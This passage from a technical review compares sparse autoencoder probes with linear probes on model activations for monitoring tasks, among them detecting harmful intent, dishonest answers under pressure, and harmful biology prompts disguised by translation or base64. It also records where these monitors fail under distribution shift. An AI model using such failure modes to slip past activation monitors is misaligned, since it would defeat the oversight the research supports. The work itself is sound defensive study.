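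Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that a practitioner with mislabelled data would ignore the validation scores and use whatever had worked best elsewhere. They therefore compared the test scores of two probes chosen in advance, logistic regression on raw activations and an SAE probe using 128 latents from the SAE with about 16,000. The SAE probe did better on a fair number of individual datasets at every noise level, but it did not outperform logistic regression on average, and its scores fell as the noise increased.

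This result most clearly contradicts the argument that SAE probes should resist wrong labels because they have fewer inputs. The L2 penalty on the raw-activation probe probably kept it from memorising most of the wrong labels, so using an SAE could add little protection.

### The same experiments on Llama-3.1-8B

The researchers repeated these experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to check that the results were not specific to Gemma. The baselines worked best at layer 16, about halfway through the model, but only by a small margin. The SAE probes used a TopK SAE from the open Llama Scope collection, with about 128,000 latents and an L0 of 55.

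With plentiful data, SAE probes were not significantly better than the baselines. Adding them to the available methods did not help with scarce or unbalanced data, and they showed no advantage with mislabelled data. The SAE probe did clearly better than the baselines on a few datasets, which had not happened with Gemma. The study does not investigate these cases. With over a hundred datasets, a few large differences could be due to chance, or this SAE could have unusually good latents for those tasks. Retraining both probes on fresh samples of the same datasets would help distinguish these explanations.

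The replication makes it less likely that the main result depends on one model or one SAE design. It is a weaker test of how good SAE probes can get, because it used a single SAE with a low L0, and on Gemma a low L0 made SAE probes worse.

### How the first results were reversed

A few months before the paper, the same researchers had reached the opposite conclusion, recommending SAE probes for scarce and mislabelled data after a two-week project with about 60 datasets. SAE probes had beaten the best of five baselines in 27% of all combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training texts. With 30% of the labels flipped, SAE probes did best on more than 40% of the datasets, and with more noise they did best on over 60%.

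These figures were weaker evidence than they appeared, because the highest win rates came from the conditions in which chance had the most influence on which probe won. At small training sizes, the SAE probes' 35% win rate was still well short of a majority, and their losses were also at their largest. Scores vary widely when probes are trained on only a handful of texts, so even two equally good methods would sometimes beat each other by a large margin. With mislabelled data, both probes learn almost nothing as the share of flipped labels approaches 50%, so each should win about half the time by luck, sometimes by a wide margin.

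The advantage disappeared when the researchers extended the collection to 113 datasets. For scarce data, they also began to choose the method for each dataset by validation AUC instead of test AUC. They report that throughout the project, including in experiments on other uses of SAE probes, promising results for SAEs repeatedly vanished once they put serious effort into a baseline. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, which makes the reversal more credible.

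Later work on some of the same datasets shows how much the baseline matters. Kramár and colleagues trained their own linear probe on Gemma-2-9B and obtained a median AUC of 0.814, against 0.944 for the logistic regression from the 113-dataset study. That difference of 0.13 is several times larger than the typical difference between SAE probes and logistic regression, so a comparison with the weaker linear probe would have made SAEs appear to help a great deal. The best new probe design in the same work exceeded the logistic regression by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

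### One to ten positive examples

The 113-dataset study reduced both classes together when it made data scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim instead kept negative examples plentiful and cut only the positive ones, on two tasks:

- For spam, they trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations on emails, with 1,750 negative examples.
- For honesty, they used Llama-3.3-70B and the MASK benchmark, with 340 negative examples. MASK first asks the model a neutral question to find out what it believes, and then puts it under pressure to give a different answer. The researchers kept only the questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that a false answer under pressure was dishonest and not merely mistaken.

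In both cases they compared training on all the negatives with training on only as many negatives as positives. They repeated each experiment with ten random samples and used balanced test sets.

Using all the negatives helped when positives were very scarce. The table shows the average improvement for the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is the share of positives a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of the negatives.

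| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

Extra negatives improve AUC only to a limited extent, which can be explained with a simple model. Many probes depend, directly or indirectly, on the difference between the average positive and the average negative text. If individual texts vary around their class average with variance s², the estimate of this difference has variance s²/n₁ + s²/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. With one positive and one negative, the variance is 2s². Increasing the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to almost exactly s², but no number of negatives can reduce it below s² because that part comes from having a single positive. With 100 positives, the variance is small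 with or without the extra negatives, so they matter less.

These averages cover whichever five probes did best, so they don't show how SAE probes in particular performed. The 13 probes tested were an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, and four versions each of linear probes, SAE probes and probes based on similarity to the class averages. The four versions combined the activations of a text's tokens in different ways. The paper includes a separate curve for each probe but no conclusion about whether SAE probes beat linear ones. It reports that attention probes had a lower AUC when trained with many negatives, though they often reached a high recall when trained on balanced data.

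The setup gave the SAE probes a reasonable chance. On Gemma they used 1,024 latents from an SAE with an L0 of 408. A much wider SAE with a lower L0 did worse, which agrees with the earlier finding that L0 matters more than width.

The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to write extra spam emails modelled on the few real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives with these synthetic emails raised the AUC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many synthetic emails as real ones generally made the probes perform worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of GPT-4o-mini, but SAE probes continued to improve. Linear probes gained moderately and then levelled off, while the similarity-based probes deteriorated badly.

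This trend could reflect the robustness expected of SAE probes. If the selected latents respond to spam and not to the style of the synthetic emails, extra emails do little harm. But a probe that starts from a lower score also has more room to improve, so the trend alone does not show that SAE probes are the better choice. It also comes from a single, fairly easy task.

### Studies that favour SAE probes

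Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, used activations from GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. They varied the number of positive training examples and kept the training classes balanced. SAE probes with 1,000 latents generally did better than linear probes on raw activations, except that they did worse on sentiment when training data were scarce.

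However, the two kinds of probe also differed in which tokens they used. The SAE probes took each latent's highest value over all the tokens of a text, while the raw-activation probes used only the last token. The SAE probes may therefore have done better because they used more of the text. Their weakness on sentiment is consistent with this explanation. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token contains most of the information about sentiment, so the other tokens mainly add noise. When they limited the SAE probe to the last token, it improved on this task, and a variant that skipped the SAE's final step of setting most latents to zero was about as good as the raw-activation probe.

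The most effective method with few labels in this study adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trains a linear probe on the raw activations at the end of the question, without an SAE. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information in one place, where the probe can use it. The method requires extra computation because the model has to process the text again together with the question. Adding an SAE did not substantially improve the results. For a developer with few labels and spare computing power, adding a question seems more promising than training an SAE.

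*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports good results for SAE probes on tasks such as detecting toxic text in several languages, with varying amounts of training data. Its method also combines latents across tokens, then sets each latent to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the raw-activation baselines again used a single token. In their own experiments with several tokens, converting latents to ones and zeros in the same way made SAE probes worse.

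The best evidence that SAE probes have an advantage with wrong labels comes from a commercial project described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. The system finds personal information in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B classifies every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The researchers mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training data, and SAE probes generally did better than raw-activation probes across this range, even on English text, where they had shown no advantage with clean labels. Proponents of SAE probes would expect this advantage to appear when labels become unreliable.

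Two details make the result less general than it seems. Most of the probes in the noise experiment were random forests, which are collections of decision trees that normally test one input at each branch. This suits latents, which often correspond to single concepts, but not raw activations, where a concept is spread over many numbers. In Goodfire's main experiments, the best classifier for raw activations was XGBoost, so the noise experiment mostly compared the best SAE probes with weaker raw-activation probes than were available. The label errors were also mild. They changed one type of personal information into another, such as a name into an address, but never confused personal information with ordinary text. In the 113-dataset study, by contrast, every flipped label was wrong about the only distinction the probe had to learn.

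SAEs also did well with scarce data outside language. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, predicted how well variants of a protein work, such as how brightly a fluorescent protein glows. They used ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences much as language models are trained on text. Laboratory measurements are expensive, so they trained their predictors on only 8, 24, 96 or 384 measured sequences. The SAE version did better than the versions without an SAE in 58% of tests.

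The target is a number rather than a class, so the researchers judged success by the rank correlation between predicted and measured values, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. The figures below are averages of their results over six sets of measurements, for randomly chosen training sequences.

| Measured sequences | SAE latents | Raw activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
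| 8 | 0.287 | 0.265 | 0.022 |
| 24 | 0.417 | 0.387 | 0.030 |
| 96 | 0.585 | 0.553 | 0.032 |
| 384 | 0.668 | 0.662 | 0.007 |

The SAE version's advantage is present with up to 96 sequences and almost gone with 384, which is roughly the pattern that Kantamneni and colleagues looked for in text but did not find. But the advantage depends heavily on one protein, green fluorescent protein. With 24 sequences, the SAE version scored 0.38 on this protein, against 0.26 for raw activations, and excluding it reduces the average difference from 0.030 to 0.012. With 8 sequences, the results for a single protein typically varied by 0.15 or more between runs, so the small average difference could easily be chance.

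The reason for any advantage must also differ from the one proposed for text. Tsui and colleagues gave the regression all 4,096 latents rather than a selected few, which is more inputs than the raw activations provide. They also trained a separate SAE for each set of measurements, on sequences related to the protein being measured, whereas Gemma Scope's SAEs have to cover language in general. An SAE trained on material close to the task may represent the relevant distinctions better, and the 113-dataset study did not test SAEs of that kind.

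## Results when the test data differ from the training data

Most of the experiments so far drew their training and test texts from the same source, which is seldom the case for a deployed probe. For example, a company may train a monitor on synthetic English prompts and then run it on real messages in several languages. Statisticians call this a covariate shift if the meaning of the label stays the same. In most tests on language models, raw-activation probes held up better than SAE probes under such shifts, although researchers had expected SAE probes to have a clear advantage. SAE probes did transfer better in an experiment at Anthropic and in Goodfire's work for Rakuten, possibly because of the text used to train those SAEs.

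### Why researchers expected SAE probes to win

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern a probe can learn. Noise predicts the training labels by accident and fails on any new text. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original data source but fails when the data shift, as when all the spam in a collection comes from one shop and mentions its name. True signal holds everywhere. With a few thousand examples, a probe can easily avoid learning noise, so its performance after a shift depends mainly on how much it relies on spurious correlations.

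Validation data from the original source cannot reveal this reliance. Suppose a probe has two inputs, one carrying true signal and the other a spurious correlation. On the original source, each input is 2 units higher on average for positive texts than for negative ones, and varies independently within each class with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUC is

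AUC = Φ(D / (√2 · s))

where D is the difference between the average scores of the two classes, s is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that adds the two inputs has D = 4 and s = √2. After a shift that makes the spurious input unrelated to the label, D falls to 2.

| Probe | AUC on the original source | AUC after the shift |
|---|---|---|
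| Uses both inputs | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Uses only the true signal | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Validation on held-out texts from the original source would select the probe that does worse after the shift, so it cannot be relied on to find a probe that uses the signal for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues hoped that sparsity would lead the probe to that signal. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, each represented by its own latent or small group of latents. If so, a probe limited to a few latents would pick these.

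The example also shows a gap in this argument, because both inputs have the same mean difference. If they were latents, the usual ranking would not place the true signal above the other input. After seeing their results, Smith and colleagues similarly suggested that an SAE may represent spurious patterns just as well as relevant ones.

### Eight shifted datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues made or borrowed shifted test sets for eight of their 113 tasks:

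- Three tasks ask whether a text contains a given phrase: "living room", "social security" or "control group". The researchers changed the language of the test texts.
- Three ask whether a historical figure was male, American or a politician. For these, the researchers altered the way names were written or used cartoon characters instead.
- Two concern grammar and logical entailment. Their test texts came from GLUE-X, which contains more extreme versions of standard language tasks.

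The researchers trained the probes on the ordinary versions of the texts, under the standard conditions with plentiful data. Each test used 300 shifted texts. As with mislabelled data, they could not rely on validation scores, so they compared logistic regression on raw activations with one SAE probe chosen in advance.

Logistic regression did better overall than the SAE probe, which did especially badly on the "living room", politician and entailment tasks. In an earlier, smaller project, the same researchers found that the differences were within the margin of error on most of eight shifted datasets. Translation was the clear exception, so it probably accounts for a good part of logistic regression's lead.

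The experiment is smaller than those on scarce or mislabelled data. With 300 balanced test texts, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so only the larger gaps on any one task are informative. The researchers also did not repeat this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Their choice of SAE may have lowered the SAE probe's scores. They used one with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114 because descriptions of its latents were publicly available, although SAEs with a higher L0 had made better probes on ordinary data.

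### The "living room" latent

The "living room" task shows how an SAE probe can fail. One latent in this SAE responds to mentions of living rooms and parlours. Used alone as a classifier, it had an AUC of 0.99 on the English test sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it did not activate at all on the French one.

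A latent that was inactive on every text would have an AUC of 0.5, because all pairs would tie. If a latent is active on a fraction q of the positive texts and on none of the negative ones, its AUC is (1 + q)/2, so it would score 0.64 by detecting 28% of the positive texts. The researchers do not explain where the remaining signal in the French sentences came from.

The researchers considered two explanations for such failures. The SAE probe might rely on latents that matched the training labels by coincidence, or its latents might be relevant but fail to respond to the shifted texts. To test which explanation was right, they took the eight latents with the largest mean difference on each of the three worst tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent from examples of text that activated it. OpenAI's o1 model then ranked the descriptions by relevance, and was told to rank latents lower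 if they seemed spurious given the shift. The researchers then trained new probes on progressively fewer latents, dropping the lowest-ranked first.

The eight latents for "living room", in o1's order, had these scores when used alone:

| What the latent responds to, according to its description | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor locations, and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
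| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Parts of a house, such as the kitchen | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Places and attractions, especially in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Technical terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The latent for technical terms seems to reflect a spurious correlation, since it did very well in English but slightly worse than guessing in French. However, the latent for laboratory equipment, which o1 ranked last, had the highest AUC in French. Either its description is wrong or it picks up a quirk of the French test set. The rank correlation between o1's order and the French scores is only 0.17 across all eight latents, but 0.75 without the laboratory equipment latent.

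Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. On the politician task, it lowered the AUC by 0.077. (The main text of the paper calls this last change an increase, but it also concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix lists it as the task on which pruning failed.)

Both gains are small for test sets of this size, and much smaller than the losses they were meant to reverse. For "living room", the single remaining latent scored only 0.64, so the probe with eight latents must have scored about 0.62, compared with a nearly perfect score in English. Spurious latents can explain only a little of that drop. The main problem is that the best latent, which is plainly relevant, does not detect the concept in French. In their earlier project, the researchers likewise found that a latent that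 identified "control group" perfectly in English did not activate on its Spanish, German or French translations. They attributed this to the SAEs' mostly English training data.

A raw-activation probe can still work after such a change more easily because its inputs are not set to zero when they fall below a threshold. Suppose the English phrase produces a value of 3 along some direction, the French phrase 0.4 and unrelated French text 0.1. A linear probe along that direction still ranks the French phrase above the unrelated text. A latent with the same direction and a threshold of 0.5 outputs zero for both. This may partly explain why logistic regression did better on the translated texts, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

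### Useful latents that the selection step misses

An SAE might have a separate latent for living rooms in French. That latent would not activate on the English training texts, so its mean difference would be zero and the probe would not include it. Pruning cannot add this latent, because it only removes latents already selected by ranking.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found evidence of this problem in a different task, deciding whether a question can be answered from the information available. They trained probes on 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a collection of reading passages with questions, using activations from a version of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions. Each SAE probe used a single latent. On unseen SQuAD questions, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 at layer 31, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe.

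They then tested the same probes on four other kinds of question, without retraining:

- On equations, where a question is unanswerable if a variable has no value, the linear probe and several latents did well.
- On passages similar to those in SQuAD, a few of the best latents matched the linear probe.
- On questions about the age of a named person, who might or might not be famous, some latents did fairly well and the linear probe did badly.
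- On yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly.

Combining several latents gave better results than the best single latent on SQuAD, but not on the other datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues searched layer 20 again using labels from the other datasets, they found good latents for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions. These differed from the latents selected by training on SQuAD. They conclude that the standard selection method can fail even when the SAE contains suitable latents.

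That conclusion is more favorable to SAEs than to SAE probes. Finding the better latents requires labels for the new kind of text, and a developer who has those labels could use them to train a probe on raw activations instead. Searching 131,000 latents for one that fits a particular dataset will also turn up some that fit by chance.

### New combinations of concepts

The linear probe's poor result on celebrities shows that raw activations do not guarantee good transfer either. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason. If a model represents more concepts than an activation has dimensions, a probe can correctly classify every combination of concepts in its training texts and still fail on a new combination.

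Suppose concepts A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and each activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. A researcher trains a linear probe to detect A. The positive training texts all contain A and B, with activation (1.8, 0.6), and the negative ones contain B and C, with activation (0.8, 1.6). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives the positive texts a score of 1.2 and the negative ones −0.8, so a threshold halfway between, at 0.2, separates them perfectly. But a new text with A and C has the activation (1, 1) and a score of 0, so the probe wrongly reports that A is absent.

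A method that first worked out which concepts were present would avoid this error, and it needs fewer dimensions to do so. With n concepts of which m are present at once, the number of dimensions required grows roughly as

m · ln(n/m) for the best non-linear methods, and (m² / ln m) · ln(n/m) for linear ones.

For a million concepts with 100 present at once, and ignoring constant factors, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one needs about 20,000. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough only for the non-linear method.

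In controlled experiments with known concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that SAEs also failed on new combinations, although their non-linearity could in principle give them an advantage. They replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination of latents separately for each activation. This did not close the gap when the algorithm used the SAE's own directions. With the true directions, the same algorithm recovered the concepts almost perfectly, so the main fault was in the directions the SAEs had learned.

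If this account is right, a better SAE could beat linear probes under distribution shift, but it doesn't follow that linear probes will usually fail in practice. Detecting one concept is easier than recovering all of them, and many real shifts may not involve combinations of concepts that mislead the probe.

### Detecting harmful intent

The clearest case of a linear probe staying accurate on shifted data comes from Google DeepMind. Smith and colleagues trained probes on activations from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B to detect prompts whose author wants to cause harm. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 shifted prompts from different collections. Some of the shifted prompts disguised harmful requests or made harmless ones look harmful in ways absent from the training set. A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUC of about 0.999 on these prompts.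 A probe that used a single latent from the original Gemma Scope SAEs could not fit even the training set. SAE probes with roughly 5 to 20 latents did almost perfectly on new prompts from the original source but distinctly worse on the shifted ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The team suspected that the SAEs might lack latents for concepts specific to chat, because they had not been trained on a chat model's replies. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. In the SAEs' favour, the team had used latents to find and remove spurious formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which probably improved the linear probe as well. The linear probe also scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could at best match it. The result is good evidence that sparsity did not make the probe more robust to the change in data,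 but a task that was harder for the linear probe would have been a better test of whether SAEs can ever help.

### Results at Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect requests for harmful information about biological weapons. They then translated a synthetic test set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. On this test set, the classifier that used sparse autoencoder latents had an AUC of 0.96, and the one that used raw activations had an AUC of 0.90. The gap was larger than on the same prompts before translation.

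This is the opposite of the "living room" result, even though both shifts involve translation. It is also a single comparison on one topic. But in another test from the same study, raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people, which also differ from the synthetic training prompts. For a monitor that will be used with human users, that shift may matter more than the shift to base64.

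Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI trained probes to detect harassment and violence in English texts and tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer between single prompts and conversations with several turns. For both harassment and violence, SAE probes transferred worse to other languages than raw-activation probes that scored the same on data like the training data. All the methods performed more alike when the conversation format changed.

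A probe that transfers worse can still score higher on new data if it started with a higher score on familiar data. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.95 on English and 0.88 on other languages, while a raw-activation probe trained on the same examples scores 0.90 and 0.87. The SAE probe loses more in the transfer but still scores higher in both settings. The SAE probes in this study often started with higher scores, so their worse transfer does not necessarily make them worse monitors. The study's other method, which adds a question about the label after the text, transferred as well as or better than the plain raw-activation probe in all four cases.

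The best practical evidence for SAE probes comes from Goodfire's detector of personal information for Rakuten. The researchers couldn't train on real customers' data for privacy reasons, so they trained every probe on synthetic messages and tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. They compared the SAE probes with random forests, XGBoost and attention probes trained on raw activations. The SAE probes found more of the personal information in real messages than any of these baselines, and their performance dropped much less from synthetic to real data. The attention probes came closest, but still did worse despite extensive tuning.

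The published transfer results omit logistic regression on raw activations, the strongest baseline in most other studies. This could matter because a flexible classifier such as XGBoost may learn more quirks of synthetic text than a linear one. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes even though a smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task was equally good at finding the exact boundaries of personal information, and better when a partial match was enough.

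### A parallel in image recognition

Image models allow a more direct test. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers have standard sets of images that differ from these photographs but have the same labels. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained linear classifiers on ImageNet using either the raw outputs of an image model or the SAE latents computed from them. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier labelled correctly for two of the models, DINOv2 and CLIP.

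| Test images | DINOv2, raw | DINOv2, SAE | CLIP, raw | CLIP, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| Newly collected photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

In tests by Olson and colleagues, SAEs improved generalisation on several of the four shifted sets, but a large loss on artistic images outweighed the gains. Averaged over all four, the SAE lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points for DINOv2 and 0.4 for CLIP. For ResNet, it lowered accuracy on every set, by 3.0 points on average across the shifted ones. The researchers conclude that SAEs improve generalisation, but add that more tuning might have improved the raw baseline.

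These SAEs were trained on ImageNet. They helped most consistently on the newly collected photographs, which resemble their training images, and did worst with DINOv2 on artistic images, most of which look different. ResNet is an exception to this pattern, and Olson and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained only on ImageNet.

### What separates the cases

The text used to train the SAE seems to explain more of the language results than any other single difference:

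| Study | Change between training and test | Text used to train the SAE | SAE probe compared with raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Translation, altered names, harder texts | General, mostly English | Worse |
| Heindrich and colleagues | New kinds of question | General | Mixed |
| Smith and colleagues | New sources and disguises | General, then chat | Worse |
| Tillman and Mossing | English to other languages | General, then chat | Worse transfer |
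| Tillman and Mossing | Format of the conversation | General, then chat | Similar transfer |
| Bricken and colleagues | Translation and encoding | General, with extra synthetic biology text | Better |
| Bricken and colleagues | Synthetic to human-written prompts | General, with extra synthetic biology text | Slightly worse |
| Goodfire | Synthetic to real messages | English and Japanese web text | Better |

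Both clear successes used SAEs whose training text suited the task. Anthropic tested this directly by comparing SAEs trained with and without the extra biology text. The extra text improved the SAE probe on every test set except the human-written one. That text was synthetic, so the SAE may have learned latents best suited to synthetic prompts. Goodfire trained its main SAE partly on Japanese text, and many of the messages to be classified were in Japanese. An SAE trained mostly on English might have failed on those messages, as one did on "living room".

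Smith and colleagues added varying amounts of their probes' training prompts to the SAEs' fine-tuning data, but saw no significant improvement on the shifted prompts. They attribute the remaining gap to a mixture of causes. The SAEs may lack some of the necessary directions or represent them badly, or harmful intent may not reduce to a few concepts.

Pooling, or how a probe combines the tokens of a text, is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic's SAE probes did best on synthetic text when they took each latent's highest value over the whole text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. But OpenAI's SAE probes also took the highest value and still transferred poorly to other languages, and Smith and colleagues found little difference between the two approaches on harmful intent. Goodfire's probes classified each token separately, so they did not have to summarise a text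 in the same way. Goodfire suggests this as one reason for its different result, along with the Japanese text, a larger shift and an SAE with fewer latents relative to the size of the activation.

The SAE probes' advantage in Anthropic's study comes from one translated test set, and in Goodfire's from one application, while the negative results cover a wider range of tasks. SAE probes could still do better on particular tasks even if they usually do worse, but developers can't tell from the original training data which tasks those will be. A developer who has an SAE trained on text like the intended users' has reason to try it, but needs some labelled examples from those users to find out whether it helps. Those examples could also be added to an ordinary linear probe's training set, and none of these studies compared which use of them would improve results more.

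## Using every token of a text instead of the last one

In several studies whose results favour SAE probes, the SAE probes used every token of a text, while the main competing probe used only the last one. Combining latents across tokens improves SAE probes on many tasks, but a raw-activation probe can also use the whole text by learning how much weight to give each token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added such probes to their baselines, the share of datasets on which SAE probes did best fell by more than half.

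### What the last token can miss

The last token's activation can contain information from the whole text, but the model uses it to predict the next token, and training does little to preserve information that doesn't help with that prediction. If someone makes a threat at the start of a long message and then writes about the weather, the activation at the final full stop may contain little information about the threat.

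The same thing can happen in short texts. One of the 113 tasks is to decide whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. In "Inwood Basketball Courts", only the first word identifies the borough. Logistic regression on the last token had an AUC of 0.780 on this task, and a probe that could use every token reached 0.872.

For other labels, the end of the text is the most informative part. A model cannot represent whether the answer to a question is right until it has processed the answer, which usually comes last, so the earlier tokens add mostly noise.

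The simplest way to use all the tokens is to average them, but this dilutes brief evidence. A latent with the value 4 on one token and zero on the other 199 has a mean of only 0.02. On the 46 datasets for which Kantamneni and colleagues list scores, SAE probes had an average AUC of 0.919 with the last token and 0.876 with the mean over all tokens. Averaging helped on a few tasks, such as recognising entertainment news, where many words in an article point to its topic and the AUC rose from 0.933 to 0.965. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging raw activations was much worse than using the last token, even after they scaled every token's activation to the same length.

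### Why max-pooling suits latents

Max-pooling keeps the highest value that each latent takes anywhere in the text. If z_ti is the value of latent i on token t, the pooled value is

m_i = max over t of z_ti

If a latent for weapons has the values 0, 0, 7, 0 and 2 on five tokens, its pooled value is 7. This number is easy to interpret because it shows how strongly the concept appeared at its peak, regardless of the text's length.

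A single entry of a raw activation usually has no such meaning, because the axes are largely arbitrary. For example, suppose a concept has the direction (1, 1) in a two-dimensional activation space. Text A has one token that expresses the concept and one neutral token. Text B has two tokens unrelated to the concept. The lower half of the table shows the same activations after the axes are rotated 45 degrees, so that the first axis lies along the concept's direction.

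| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the original axes | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |
| Max-pooled result | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Activations on the rotated axes | (1.41, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, −1.41) and (0, 1.41) |
| Max-pooled result | (1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41) |

The two texts have the same pooled result on the original axes, so every probe must give them the same score. This happens because pooling combines the 1s from different tokens in text B into a vector that matches the concept, although neither token expresses it. On the rotated axes, a probe can tell the texts apart from the first number alone.

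Rotating the activations makes no difference to a linear probe on the last token. If R is the rotation, a probe with weights Rw gives the rotated activation Rx the same score as before, (Rw) · (Rx) = w · x, and the L2 penalty is also the same because rotation preserves the length of w. The same is true of a probe on the average over tokens, since the mean of the rotated activations is the rotated mean. The maximum of the rotated activations is generally not the rotated maximum, so the result of max-pooling depends on which axes describe the activations, and an SAE supplies axes that often correspond to concepts.

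Another possible drawback of max-pooling raw activations is that the pooled values depend partly on the length of the text. If an entry varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, its highest value averages about 1.5 over 10 tokens and about 3.2 over 1,000. A latent that is exactly zero on most tokens should be less affected.

Tillman and Mossing max-pooled their SAE's values before the step that sets most of them to zero, and the resulting probes did about as well as probes on ordinary max-pooled latents. Max-pooling raw activations lowered performance in the same study. These results suggest that the SAE's benefit in this setting comes from its directions and not from sparsity as such.

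Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, however, found that max-pooling helped probes on both latents and raw activations on their synthetic prompts. This does not contradict the example, which shows only that pooling on arbitrary axes can make some texts hard to tell apart. If a prompt's evidence lies well before its end, including it crudely may be better than leaving it out.

Max-pooling latents also loses information, because it discards the order of the tokens and which latents were active together. "He threatened her with a knife" and "He threatened to resign, then used a knife to cut the cake" could activate the same latents for threats and knives. The method is therefore poorly suited to labels that depend on how parts of a text relate to each other.

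### Max-pooled latents as detectors of harmful text

Bricken and colleagues tested their detectors of harmful biology prompts, which they had trained on synthetic text, on several other synthetic sets and one set written by people. All the probes used the middle layer of the model. The researchers ran the comparison on two models:

- On a small 18-layer model, max-pooled latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better.
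- On Claude 3 Sonnet, with an SAE of 1 million latents, max-pooled latents did best on the synthetic sets, but raw activations were slightly ahead on the human-written set.

Both SAEs' training data included the extra biology text. With max-pooling, the latents outperformed raw activations on every synthetic set, but both kinds of probe did better on the human-written prompts when they used the last token. The researchers do not know why, but they point out that max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, which may let it overfit to synthetic text.

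Chat models are trained on conversations with tags that mark the human's and the assistant's turns. Bricken and colleagues recommend including these tags in the training data of both the SAE and the classifier if the model was trained with them. Adding them to the classifier's data improved the SAE probes. The raw-activation probes also needed consistent tags, so a comparison with inconsistent tags could understate the performance of either kind of probe.

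The study covers a single topic, and the researchers present it as preliminary. They call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters more than the particular benefits of latents. This advice fits the results, since the SAE probes' lead was small and did not extend to human-written prompts.

Tillman and Mossing tested the approach on more varied tasks, using activations from about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o. For harassment and violence, they used 2,610 passages labelled by experts. For wrong answers, they took questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o, and had the model answer each one five times. They kept a question only if all five answers were right or all five were wrong, so that a lucky guess was less likely to count as knowledge. The sentiment task used about 10,000 film reviews.

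Their SAE had 512,000 latents. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of activations from the base model, then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat, but on no data specific to the four tasks. During training, its TopK rule kept 64 latents per token. For probing, they replaced this rule with a single threshold that left 64 latents active on average, so each latent could be computed separately.

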